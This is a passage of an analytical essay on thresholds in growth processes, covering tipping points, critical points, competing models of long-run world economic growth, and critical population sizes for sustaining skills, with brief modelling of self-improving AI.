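The two terms are equal when N = a/b. Below that size, growth is nearly exponential, and above it, growth is nearly hyperbolic with p = 2. The table uses a = 3% a year, a/b = 100 and a starting value of N = 1.

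| N | Years from the start | Growth rate per year | Share of growth from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.03% | 1% |
| 10 | 73.9 | 3.3% | 9% |
| 50 | 117.2 | 4.5% | 33% |
| 100 | 130.7 | 6% | 50% |
| 200 | 140.3 | 9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 150.7 | 33% | 91% |

N reaches 100 after about 131 years and goes to infinity about 23 years later. The growth rate is always 3% plus 0.03% for each unit of N, so there is no break. Yet the law isn't self-similar, because growth is nearly exponential at 10 inventions but not at 1,000. The size 100 is special only as the middle of a gradual change. Pairs account for a tenth of growth when N is 11 and nine tenths when N is 900, and N takes 73 years to get from one to the other, so the change has no single date.

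A simple model from a forum debate about self-improving AI has the same structure. With the letters changed to avoid a clash, it is

dA/dt = h + sA

where A is the quality of AI, h is the constant contribution of human researchers and s is the rate at which AI improves itself. Human effort dominates while A is below h/s, and self-improvement dominates above it. Suppose people add 1 unit a year, s is 10% a year and A starts at zero. AI contributes as much as people do after 6.9 years, when A is 10. Progress at that moment is exactly twice as fast as people alone could make it.

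In this model, self-improvement takes over without an explosion, and growth shifts from linear to exponential. The absolute gain per year keeps rising, but the proportional growth rate falls from 20% a year at the crossover towards 10%. Growth would be hyperbolic only if the self-improvement term grew faster than A itself, as the number of pairs does in the law for inventions.

The model also assumes that s is constant. An engine without its pistons moves only as fast as people push it, however good the other parts are, and AI might likewise contribute almost nothing to its own improvement until some last component was in place. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this possibility for the human brain, where several abilities may each have had to become good enough before the combination worked. If s jumped from nearly zero to a high value, self-improvement could take over abruptly. Early steam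 engines, by contrast, were inefficient but pumped water from mines for decades before any could haul itself along, so partial versions of the machine did useful work. Knowing the size of the crossover can't show which case is closer to AI, because the cases differ in how s depends on A.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is an unstable level of the growing quantity itself. Below it the process dies out, and above it the process grows. A messaging service is a typical case, since few people keep an app that hardly any of their friends use. A simple equation for it is

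dx/dt = cx(x − m)(1 − x)

where x is the share of potential users who have joined, m is the tipping point and c sets the pace. Suppose m is 20% and c is 5 a year. If 21% of people have joined, membership grows by 4% a year at first, and 90% have joined within four and a half years. If 19% have joined, membership shrinks by 4% a year at first, and after six and a half years only 1% are left. At exactly 20% nothing happens, but any disturbance sends the number one way or the other.

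At a tipping point, unlike in the pile, a single campaign or accident can have a permanent effect. A firm that pays people to join a messaging service can stop paying once membership is safely past 20%, and the service will grow unaided. Adding extra neutrons to a pile with k = 0.99 raises the count for a while, but every extra chain dies out and the pile returns to its old level.

Changing one sign in the law for inventions turns a crossover size into a tipping point. If people forget inventions at 3% a year, and new ones come only from pairs of existing ones, the law is dN/dt = −aN + bN². With a/b still at 100, a stock of 99 inventions shrinks, while a stock of 101 grows without limit and reaches its singularity after about 154 years. A society that starts below 100 eventually grows past that size under the first law, but never does under the second without help.

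Tipping points are hard to see in a record of growth. The growth rate is close to zero on both sides of one, so a product that is about to succeed looks much like one that is about to fail. In the messaging example, growth peaks at 80% a year, when membership reaches 60%, so an observer who took the point of fastest growth as the tipping point would place it at three times its true level. The available records are also a biased sample, because most services that started below their tipping points have vanished from view.

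### Outside marks

The fourth kind of threshold does not itself affect the curve that crosses it. Suppose a new source of power costs four times as much as its established rival, and its price falls by 10% a year while the rival's stays constant. The prices meet after about 13 years. The new source's price falls at the same rate before and after that year, and if the rival's price had been half as high, the two would have met more than six years later. Crossing the threshold can affect sales, however, because buyers who had no reason to switch when the new source cost 101% of the rival's price have one when it costs 99%.

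In real markets, buyers pay different prices and have different needs, so a threshold that is sharp for each buyer may be gradual across the whole market. Crossing a threshold can also change the curve afterward. If manufacturers learn to produce more cheaply as sales grow, reaching parity speeds up the fall in price, and a threshold that was initially external to the curve starts a feedback loop.

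The moment when bacteria in a dish become visible is an outside mark of this sort, because it depends on the human eye and doesn't affect how fast the bacteria double. Human performance is the same kind of mark for machines, unless passing it changes how machines improve. Such marks can matter enormously to people, but finding one doesn't show that the growth law has changed.

### Critical points with no characteristic scale

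Some physical systems have a threshold and also look the same at every scale. One example is percolation, a model physicists use to study how a liquid gets through porous rock. Each square of a very large grid is filled with probability q, independently of the others, and filled squares that share an edge form a cluster. When q is low, all the clusters are small. When q rises past about 0.593, a single cluster stretches across the whole grid, and a liquid that moves only through filled squares can get from one side to the other.

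That value of q is a threshold in the strictest sense, but the pattern has no characteristic size exactly at that value. It contains clusters of every size, and a cluster ten times as large is about 113 times as rare, whether the comparison is between 100 squares and 1,000 or between a million and ten million. The grid therefore looks statistically the same from close up and from far away. On either side of the threshold, it loses this symmetry. Clusters then have a typical largest width, which becomes about two and a half times as large whenever the distance to the threshold halves.

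Chain reactions behave similarly. At exactly k = 1, once chains are long, a chain with ten times as many neutrons is about 32 times as rare. Every chain eventually dies out, but the average size is infinite because the rare long chains are so long. At k = 0.99, the pattern holds only up to a certain size, and chains of hundreds of thousands of neutrons almost never occur.

Percolation also shows that a real threshold doesn't have to produce a jump. On an infinite grid, the share of squares in the spanning cluster is zero at the threshold and then rises very steeply but continuously. On a small grid, even the threshold is blurred, since chance may produce a path across the grid at q = 0.55 and block one at q = 0.63. Someone looking for a jump in the size of the largest cluster on a grid of a hundred squares might well conclude that nothing special happens.

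A critical point is scale-free in that its clusters look alike across sizes at one value of q. An exponential is self-similar in a different sense, since it looks alike across dates and keeps a fixed doubling time. So evidence that some feature of technology has no typical size, such as inventions whose effects range from trivial to vast, doesn't count against a threshold in another variable. It isn't good evidence for one either, because many processes far from a critical point produce similar distributions.

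### What a threshold claim has to specify

A claim that growth has a threshold can be tested if it specifies the variable, its threshold value, and what changes at that value. Fermi specified all three when he claimed that the neutron count would stop levelling off at about 56 layers.

Kurzweil's threshold for computers has a variable and a value, but his estimate shows only that a computer could then simulate a brain, so the threshold is a mark set from outside the growth process. The people Smith hears from in San Francisco say what would change at their threshold, which is that AI would improve itself almost at once. But they treat self-sustaining growth and fast growth as one condition, and the two were separate in the Chicago pile. A feedback loop can become self-sustaining and still take hours to grow noticeably.

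*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the threshold could depend on a model's size, its long-term memory, its ability to build a smarter successor, or some combination of these. It gives no value for any of them, so the claim can't be used to predict a date, and another year of smooth progress can't refute it. Fermi could predict when his reactor would reach its threshold because he knew which ratio to track as layers were added. For an AI that builds smarter successors, the closest equivalent would be a record of how much further improvement each improvement had led to. A chart of rising capabilities doesn't show this.

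## World economic history: one accelerating curve or several growth phases

The longest record that might show a threshold in growth is that of world population and output. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings may each have taken thousands of years, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. No constant growth rate fits both facts, so all sides accept that growth has sped up, but they disagree about how. Growth may have followed one scale-free law with p above 1 throughout. It may have passed through a few exponential phases, each much faster than the last. Or it may have changed in kind once, when some countries industrialised.

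### Von Foerster's hyperbola

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. They published it in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". With t as the calendar year, the formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is almost exactly the hyperbola with p = 2, on which doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. The three writers had a reason to expect such a curve. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact between people. But people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, and the number of such contacts depends on population size.

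The exact day need not be taken seriously, and Roodman suspects that the formula's three creators picked it informally before fitting the rest. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) notes that the population was still finite a month before the predicted date. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people for the first week of October 2026, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

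Population growth fell below the rate implied by the curve about twenty years before total population fell below the curve itself. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak of population growth in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and the rate has since halved. The formula gave only 1.7% for 1968, so population was then growing faster than predicted. Growth fell below the predicted rate around the mid-1970s, but the total was already above the curve and did not cross it until around 1995, at a little under 6 billion. By 2020 the formula gave 27 billion people, increasing by 14% a year.

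### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a mechanism, in which more people have more ideas and more ideas feed more people. In a simple version of his model, the amount of land is fixed and output depends on technology, Z, and population, P:

output = Z × P^α

The power α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land each add less than the last. Kremer then assumed, after Malthus, that income per person always returns to subsistence. When technology improves, people raise more children until the gain is used up. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so that technology grows at a rate gP, where g is a constant. Putting the two assumptions together gives

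dP/dt = [g/(1 − α)] P²

which is the power law with p = 2.

To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and asked how the growth rate in each interval depended on population at its start. For the series up to 1960, he estimated p at 2.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another version of the regression gave 2.03. Both are far from 1, the value for exponential growth.

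Kremer also compared land masses that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. His model predicts that, if they started with similar technology, the largest would pull ahead because they held the most people. By 1500 the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa were the most densely settled and had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, while Tasmania had the simplest tools. This order fits the prediction, but there are only a handful of cases, and the land masses also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame. The comparison supports the claim that large populations innovate faster, but it doesn't show that they do so by a single law, because larger regions would also reach farming or industry first if each required a minimum population.

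### Roodman's curve with chance and decay

Kremer's regression treats history's accidents as errors added to each interval separately. In reality a plague in one century leaves fewer people to have ideas in the next. Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model in which shocks feed into later growth. It amounts to

dY/dt = sY^p + δY + random shocks

where Y is world product, s sets the pace at which output leads to more output, and δ is usually negative and stands for decay.

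Roodman's model, fitted to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, gives p = 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This agrees well with Korotayev's finding in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that until the 1970s population followed a hyperbola and world product followed the square of one, which has p = 1.5. The median date at which the model reaches infinity is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 10^−69. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, and the probability holds only if the model is correct. Fitted to population alone, the model gives a median date of 2175. Fitted to output per person, it fails, because the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

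This law is not strictly scale-free, because its decay term creates a tipping point, an output below which decay outweighs growth. When Roodman extends the data back a million years, he estimates the tipping point at about $77 million a year, ignoring the shocks. That would support about 190,000 people at subsistence. The series starts with 125,000 people, so 98% of simulated histories from that date never take off. Roodman thinks this could mean that humanity was lucky, or that one set of constants can't describe life both before and after language.

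He also simulated an economy in which output is reinvested in technology, capital, population and skills, all of which wear out. He ran it twice, starting every stock except population at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher start stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the one that started 0.3% lower decayed and never recovered. A long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise therefore doesn't require the rules to change when the rise begins, but there could still have been a threshold earlier.

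### Hanson's three exponentials

Robin Hanson doubts that any single law covers the whole record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) follows historians in dividing the past into foraging, farming and industry, and gives each its own exponential. In a May 2000 revision, he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product since two million BC, minimising the errors on a logarithmic scale.

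Simply adding four exponentials gave an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola missed by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson preferred a model with three exponentials and an adjustable transition between each pair. If x and y are the outputs of the older and newer modes, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. A large value of a makes the switch abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The average error falls slightly, to 1.7%.

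| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | Value of a at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

World product has never doubled in 6.3 years, the figure in the last row. That is the limit the doubling time would approach once the transition to industry was over, and the transition is extremely slow. In Hanson's formula, the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the rates of the two modes. Industry's weight rises from 10% in about 1806 to 90% in about 2234, which is 68 of industry's doubling times. The same rise took farming some 2,400 years, but that is fewer than three of farming's doubling times. So the model that is supposed to show distinct phases has one sharp transition and one so gradual that it is barely a transition. Over the last two centuries,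 its growth rate rises a little every year.

Hanson's models should also be expected to fit better than a hyperbola because they have eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three. The earliest data are doubtful too. Hanson took his population figure for 750,000 BC, half a million, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied Weiss's assumed area by his assumed population density and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained a mistake.

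The three exponentials cannot all have been running from the start, although the arithmetic implies that they were. Extending farming back to two million BC at close to its later growth rate gives an absurdly small fraction of one person's output. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches some size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy offers more chances to discover one. Either way, the phases depend on a threshold that his curves do not locate. He points to scientific journals as a possible sign that the industrial mode was growing unnoticed inside the old economy. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product was doubling roughly once a century.

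Hanson also estimated that if a fourth mode sped up growth as much as earlier modes had, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the December revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) describes a doubling time of days and says the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. That forecast relies on two transitions between human economies and an earlier transition from the growth of animal brains, which Hanson admits is not comparable. Roodman adds that if each mode leads to a faster one after a similar amount of growth, the phases converge on a finite date, like the S-curves that arrived at halving intervals.

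### Industrialisation as a change of regime

Many economists think that growth followed different rules before and after industrialisation, and they have tried to explain what caused the change. Roodman considers the most comprehensive attempt to be the "unified growth theory" that Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000.

Their theory begins with something like Kremer's loop. Population and technology grow slowly together, and parents spend any extra income on more children. Schooling does little for a child who will farm as the grandparents did. But educated people cope better with unfamiliar methods, so schooling starts to pay once technology changes fast enough. Parents then begin to educate their children, educated people speed up technological change, and the return to schooling rises further. For a while families can afford both more children and more schooling, but eventually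 they choose to have fewer children and educate each one more. The threshold is therefore a rate of technological change, and population growth pushes the economy up to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the economy tips into faster growth. Suppose schooling becomes worthwhile when technology improves by more than 0.2% a year. Each 0.1 percentage points above that threshold leads to enough schooling to add 0.15 points, up to a maximum of 1.5. If population alone produces progress of 0.19% a year, schooling isn't worthwhile and progress stays at that rate. If it produces 0.21%, the extra 0.01 points lead to enough schooling to add 0.015, which leads to more schooling, until technology improves by 1.71% a year. A population roughly 10% larger has made progress nine times as fast. Progress would stay fast even if population then fell back to its earlier level, because schooling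 now adds enough progress to keep itself worthwhile. This is a feedback threshold like the one in the Chicago pile, except that growth here settles at a new steady rate instead of continuing until someone stops it.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott explained the change differently in 2002. In their model, people can produce goods in two ways. The old way needs land, which is in fixed supply, so population growth keeps wages near subsistence. The modern way needs only labour and capital. It improves steadily from the beginning, but nobody uses it while the old way is cheaper. If the modern way begins with a tenth of the old way's output per worker and improves by 1% a year relative to it, it will take about 230 years to become worth using. After that, land no longer limits production, so population growth stops dragging wages down and living standards begin to rise.

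The point at which the modern method becomes profitable is close to an externally set threshold, though the whole economy follows a different growth law after crossing it. The model doesn't explain who was improving the modern method before anyone used it, which is a large gap. Hansen and Prescott assume the improvement, and therefore the date of industrialisation. Galor and Weil at least derive the improvement in their model from population growth.

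Historians give similar explanations for particular places. Garfinkel summarises Robert Allen's in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high in a country with unusually cheap coal, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel were worth inventing there and hardly anywhere else. Paul Christiano replied that if trade had already caused a great acceleration before this tipping point, that earlier acceleration was what needed explaining. A theory that explains only the nineteenth century does not account for growth in the previous three hundred years.

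### How much anyone knows about growth before 1500

All these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. In the 2020 review *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Published estimates of ancient population seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's work. The most widely used source is a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who often inferred a region's population from a general view of its economy, so it is circular for economists to use their figures to measure the economy.

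Output is even harder to estimate, because for most of the past it is a guess about population multiplied by a guess about subsistence income. The usual figures come from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated income per person back to AD 1. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* points out that nobody in the reign of Augustus was conducting the surveys that such figures normally rely on. Maddison estimated that average world income fell from $467 to $453 between AD 1 and 1000, while Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated that it rose from $404 to $494. For dates without an estimate, Roodman assumed that income moved with population, so his series shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians think that survivors in Europe became better off.

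Errors in early population estimates are large enough to create or erase an apparent acceleration. The McEvedy and Jones series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population grew by 0.037% a year before AD 1 and by 0.061% a year afterwards. One database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for AD 1. If the true figure was above about 230 million, which is well within that range, growth did not accelerate between the two periods. The series also departs from a smooth hyperbola over shorter intervals. Population more than tripled in the thousand years before AD 1 but grew by little more than half in the thousand years after.

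Garfinkel put the question to the population data with a regression like Kremer's, but stopped at 1700 so that the industrial era couldn't influence the answer. The estimates of p now cover a wide range:

| Estimate | Data | p |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population, about AD 1 to 1960 | 2.01 |
| Kremer | Population, to 1960 | 2.22 |
| Roodman | World product, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 1.55 |
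| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | About 1.5 |
| Garfinkel | Population, to 1700 | Roughly 0.8 to 1.5 |

Garfinkel's range includes 1, so the older data are compatible with exponential growth. Much of the case for a hyperbola must therefore come from the last three centuries, which the other theories treat as a new regime. Garfinkel concluded that the evidence fits a single transition at least as well as a hyperbola. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates the role of innovation in early growth, much of which came from clearing land and the spread of existing crops and animals.

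Garfinkel's critics made two good points. Roodman answered that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether p equals 2, when any value above 1 gives accelerating growth and a singularity, and Garfinkel's range includes such values. Christiano objected that a regression on many noisy intervals can miss a trend that a comparison of distant dates would reveal. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, which nobody believes. But he conceded that the argument depends on the figure for AD 1. If the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning implies a hundredfold increase before AD 1, which is "way more plausible". *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the Cold Takes blog about this exchange, still describes accelerating growth as a reasonable but ambiguous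 fit.

### The slowdown since about 1970

The data for recent decades are far better, and they count against an unbroken hyperbola. For Roodman's model to reach infinity in 2047, world product should have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. It grew an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Since 1960, each successive observation has fallen lower in the range his model predicted for it.

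The main cause is the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so population surges, and then birth rates fall too. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Kremer's loop requires people to have more children when their incomes rise, and they stopped doing so. A larger population may still produce more ideas, but the extra income from those ideas no longer makes the population grow.

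Even if one hyperbolic law with p above 1 held from the first farmers until the 1960s, that law changed at a threshold, when families became rich enough, or schooling valuable enough, for parents to want fewer children. This demographic transition slowed growth, and it is the clearest change of regime in the whole record.

Hanson's preferred model does no better. It predicted that the growth rate would climb from 5% in 2000 to 5.5% in 2020, which would have multiplied world product by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but world product only doubled. His plain sum of exponentials, with a final doubling time of 15 years, comes closer but also predicts too much growth. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials would have predicted a 35-fold increase by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold increase, while the preferred model would have predicted 22-fold.

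Theories of a single change of regime fit the record best, though they don't fully explain why growth has stayed so constant over the last two centuries. Galor and Weil's model predicts that fertility falls as growth matures, and Hansen and Prescott's settles into steady growth. Income per person in the United States has risen by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. But Roodman notes that standard economic models produce steady growth only when their builders assume that some outside factor grows at a constant rate. Charles Jones proposed that population growth might be this factor, yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at the same pace.

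### Whether the record can tell them apart

The data can't settle whether growth before 1700 followed one noisy hyperbola or rose in steps. The only simple claims that are clearly false are that growth was exponential throughout and that it still follows a hyperbola.

Some evidence suggests that growth came in steps. If growth followed one law with random shocks, output should land above and below expectation without a pattern. Roodman instead found long runs, with output climbing further above expectation in 1820, 1870 and 1913 and falling steadily relative to expectation after 1960. When he fitted his model only to data before 1700, it put the chance of output as high as 1820's at about one in ten. This is mild evidence against a single law, and he accepts that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over.

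Christiano objected that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies doesn't show that the change was sudden. If trade, schooling, law, finance and energy each improved at different times, their combined effect would look continuous. A jump would need a single cause, or several causes with a reason to change together. He found the case for a jump more convincing at the start of farming, when people began to get more food from growing it than from finding it. Garfinkel replied that the changes around industrialisation did happen within a few centuries, even if no one can explain why, and he rates the two accounts about equally plausible.

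The evidence is limited more by imprecise dates than by the length of history. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a constant pace from an accelerating one, if the observer knows exactly when each arrived and how fast the process started. They derived their formula for a model of AI research, and it is most accurate for small improvements. Applied loosely to doublings of world product, with Roodman's p of 1.55, it gives a requirement of about six doublings, and there have been more than fifteen since 10,000 BC. But nobody knows the date of an ancient doubling to within several centuries, and the formula doesn't cover the harder task of distinguishing smooth acceleration from acceleration in steps.

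Another fit to world totals is unlikely to help, because adding regions together hides steps. If a dozen regions each jumped to a higher growth rate in a different millennium, the world's growth rate would rise gradually, as it does in hyperbolic growth. Archaeologists can study regions separately by counting radiocarbon dates, on the assumption that more people left more datable remains. The studies that Garfinkel collected show distinct surges in several regions, which their authors often link to the start of intensive agriculture. Christiano suspected that some of those authors had dated "intensive agriculture" by the surge itself. Garfinkel thought this was possible, and put the chance that such studies can't help decide the question at about one in three. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, proposes a test using an earlier period. If his phases are real, foragers' capacities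 should have grown at a fairly smooth rate throughout the two million years before farming.

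## Critical sizes of populations, cities and stocks of inventions

World totals can hide abrupt changes, so a critical size may be easier to find in smaller units. Anthropologists have asked how many people a group needs to keep a difficult skill alive. Urban researchers have asked how a city's output depends on its population, and several theorists have modelled how quickly new tools appear when people combine old ones.

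### How many learners a skill needs

A small group can lose a skill even if everyone tries to learn it from the best person available. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a group in which every learner copies the most skilled member. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few end up better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better.

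If z is the average level of skill, its change from one generation to the next is

Δz = −L + S(0.577 + ln N)

Here L is the typical loss in copying and S measures how much the copies vary. Variety helps, because the next generation learns only from the best copy. The logarithm comes from the lopsided distribution Henrich chose for copying errors, on which each doubling of N raises the expected best attempt by the same amount. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical number of learners:

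N* = e^(L/S − 0.577)

The table applies this to four skills of increasing difficulty, with changes in units of S.

| Difficulty (L/S) | Critical number of learners | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

N* is a feedback threshold because it is the number of learners at which each generation passes on exactly as much skill as it received. In Henrich's example, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 moves only one of the four skills from improvement to decline. The two easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, and the hardest was already declining. Henrich expects the decline to stop once people settle for simpler tools that they can copy more accurately.

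Even in this model, the effect of size is smooth. Halving the number of learners lowers the change in skill per generation by 0.69S, whether the number falls from 4,000 to 2,000 or from 400 to 200, and a group just below the critical number loses skill very slowly. Each skill has a sharp critical size, but there is no such threshold for the whole toolkit of a society with many skills. If there are a hundred possible skills, with difficulties of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, a thousand learners can sustain 74 of them, two thousand can sustain 81 and four thousand can sustain 88.

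### Tasmania

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, the smallest of the land masses in Kremer's comparison. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago and lost contact with the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which the model allows because they are easier to make.

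Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. Leaving out children, the old and whichever sex did not practise a given craft, he gets about 800 learners. He doesn't think the cold, wet climate explains the Tasmanians' simple toolkit, because foragers in the similar climate of Tierra del Fuego used bows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

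Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the evidence of loss. Henrich's list of missing technologies mixes things the Tasmanians gave up with things they may never have had. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards the Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, though Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women often had to tow while swimming. If an easy craft disappeared while harder ones survived, that contradicts the model's prediction that harder crafts are lost first.

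Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, which they left for a separate paper. Vaesen and colleagues answered with a letter whose title calls the Tasmanian effect a red herring. The original case for a critical size is weak because it rests on one island, an inferred fall in the number of learners, and a list of losses that specialists disagree about.

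The critics also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and Vaesen and colleagues found no effect of population size in simulations where people learned only from a parent or copied whatever was most common. The reply to this objection is stronger. Henrich's original paper already included learning from parents. If people copy the best only a tenth of the time, every change in the table becomes a tenth as large, but the critical numbers stay the same. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever learns from someone better, and Henrich and colleagues cite foragers who learn first from their parents and later from great hunters.

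### Looking for a critical density

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, divided the learners in Henrich's model into many groups. People first learned from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult, and some moved between groups. In results averaged over 100 runs of 100 generations each, adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference to skill. Skill depended instead on how closely the groups were packed and how far people moved. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as dense as the other, the denser half accumulated more skill, even though people could move between the two.

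The three researchers then looked for a critical density in the archaeological record. Art, ornaments, musical instruments and more elaborate tools became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago. The researchers used genetic data to estimate Europe's effective population at that time, which is roughly the number of people who contributed to later generations. Their estimate was 2,905, or about one person per 3,000 square kilometres. They treated this density as critical and calculated when other regions reached it.

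By this estimate, sub-Saharan Africa reached the density about 101,000 years ago, fairly close to the first scattered signs of similar behaviour there. The Middle East and North Africa reached it about 40,000 years ago, which also fits the archaeological evidence. However, southern Asia reached it about 22,000 years before the archaeological change there, and northern and central Asia about 18,000 years before. Population density also does not explain why the African innovations disappeared for tens of thousands of years, since the genetic estimates show no fall in population at that time. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method may have missed a temporary fall, and that groups in southern Asia may have had too little contact with one another.

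This was a proper test of a threshold because it named a variable and gave a value, but that value was very uncertain. The estimate for Europe ranged from 280 to 15,934 people, a 57-fold difference. Vaesen and colleagues add that later genetic work reverses the pattern, since when the new behaviour appeared in each place, populations were shrinking in Africa and at a historic low in Europe.

Comparisons between living or recent societies test only whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that also tested a rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two found an effect of population. One of these, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found that small islands had simpler fishing tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues,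 2013) found that population also predicted the toolkits of 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, however, surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu* found that the risk of food shortages predicted toolkits better than population density did.

Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census counts for groups in constant contact with their neighbours, rather than the number of people who share information. The criticism is fair and may explain why isolated islands gave a positive result. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can blame any failure on unmeasured contact. Even a perfect correlation between population and toolkit size would not show a critical size, since the hundred skills in the earlier example would produce one without any sudden jump in toolkit size.

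### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. According to Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, larger groups were less likely to let a tool deteriorate, more likely to improve it, and more likely to keep both kinds of tool in use. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

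Results from other experiments also conflict, perhaps because learners had different kinds of access to earlier work. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had people complete puzzles after seeing the previous generation's attempts. Each successive generation solved more pieces when people saw three attempts, but not when they saw one. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with 543 students making paper planes. Flights became 1.21 metres longer over eight generations when each student saw one earlier plane, but did not improve when each saw two or four.

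Fay's participants had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, and their copies became less accurate as the number of planes rose. Derex's participants could pick one successful player to learn from, which is much closer to Henrich's model. Together, the experiments suggest that group size helps when people can find the best example and study it properly. None of them shows a critical size, and comparing groups of 2 to 16 people gives little evidence about a threshold that might lie near 1,000.

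More contact can also hurt innovation that depends on combining different ideas. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which fully connected groups soon settled on similar solutions and then innovated more slowly than partly connected groups. In models that include both the loss and the recombination of skills, groups do best at an intermediate level of contact. A single critical number of people therefore can't capture these effects, even in theory.

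### Cities and scaling exponents

In 2007 the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities in the United States, Germany and China. They proposed that many urban quantities follow the law

Y = Y₀N^β

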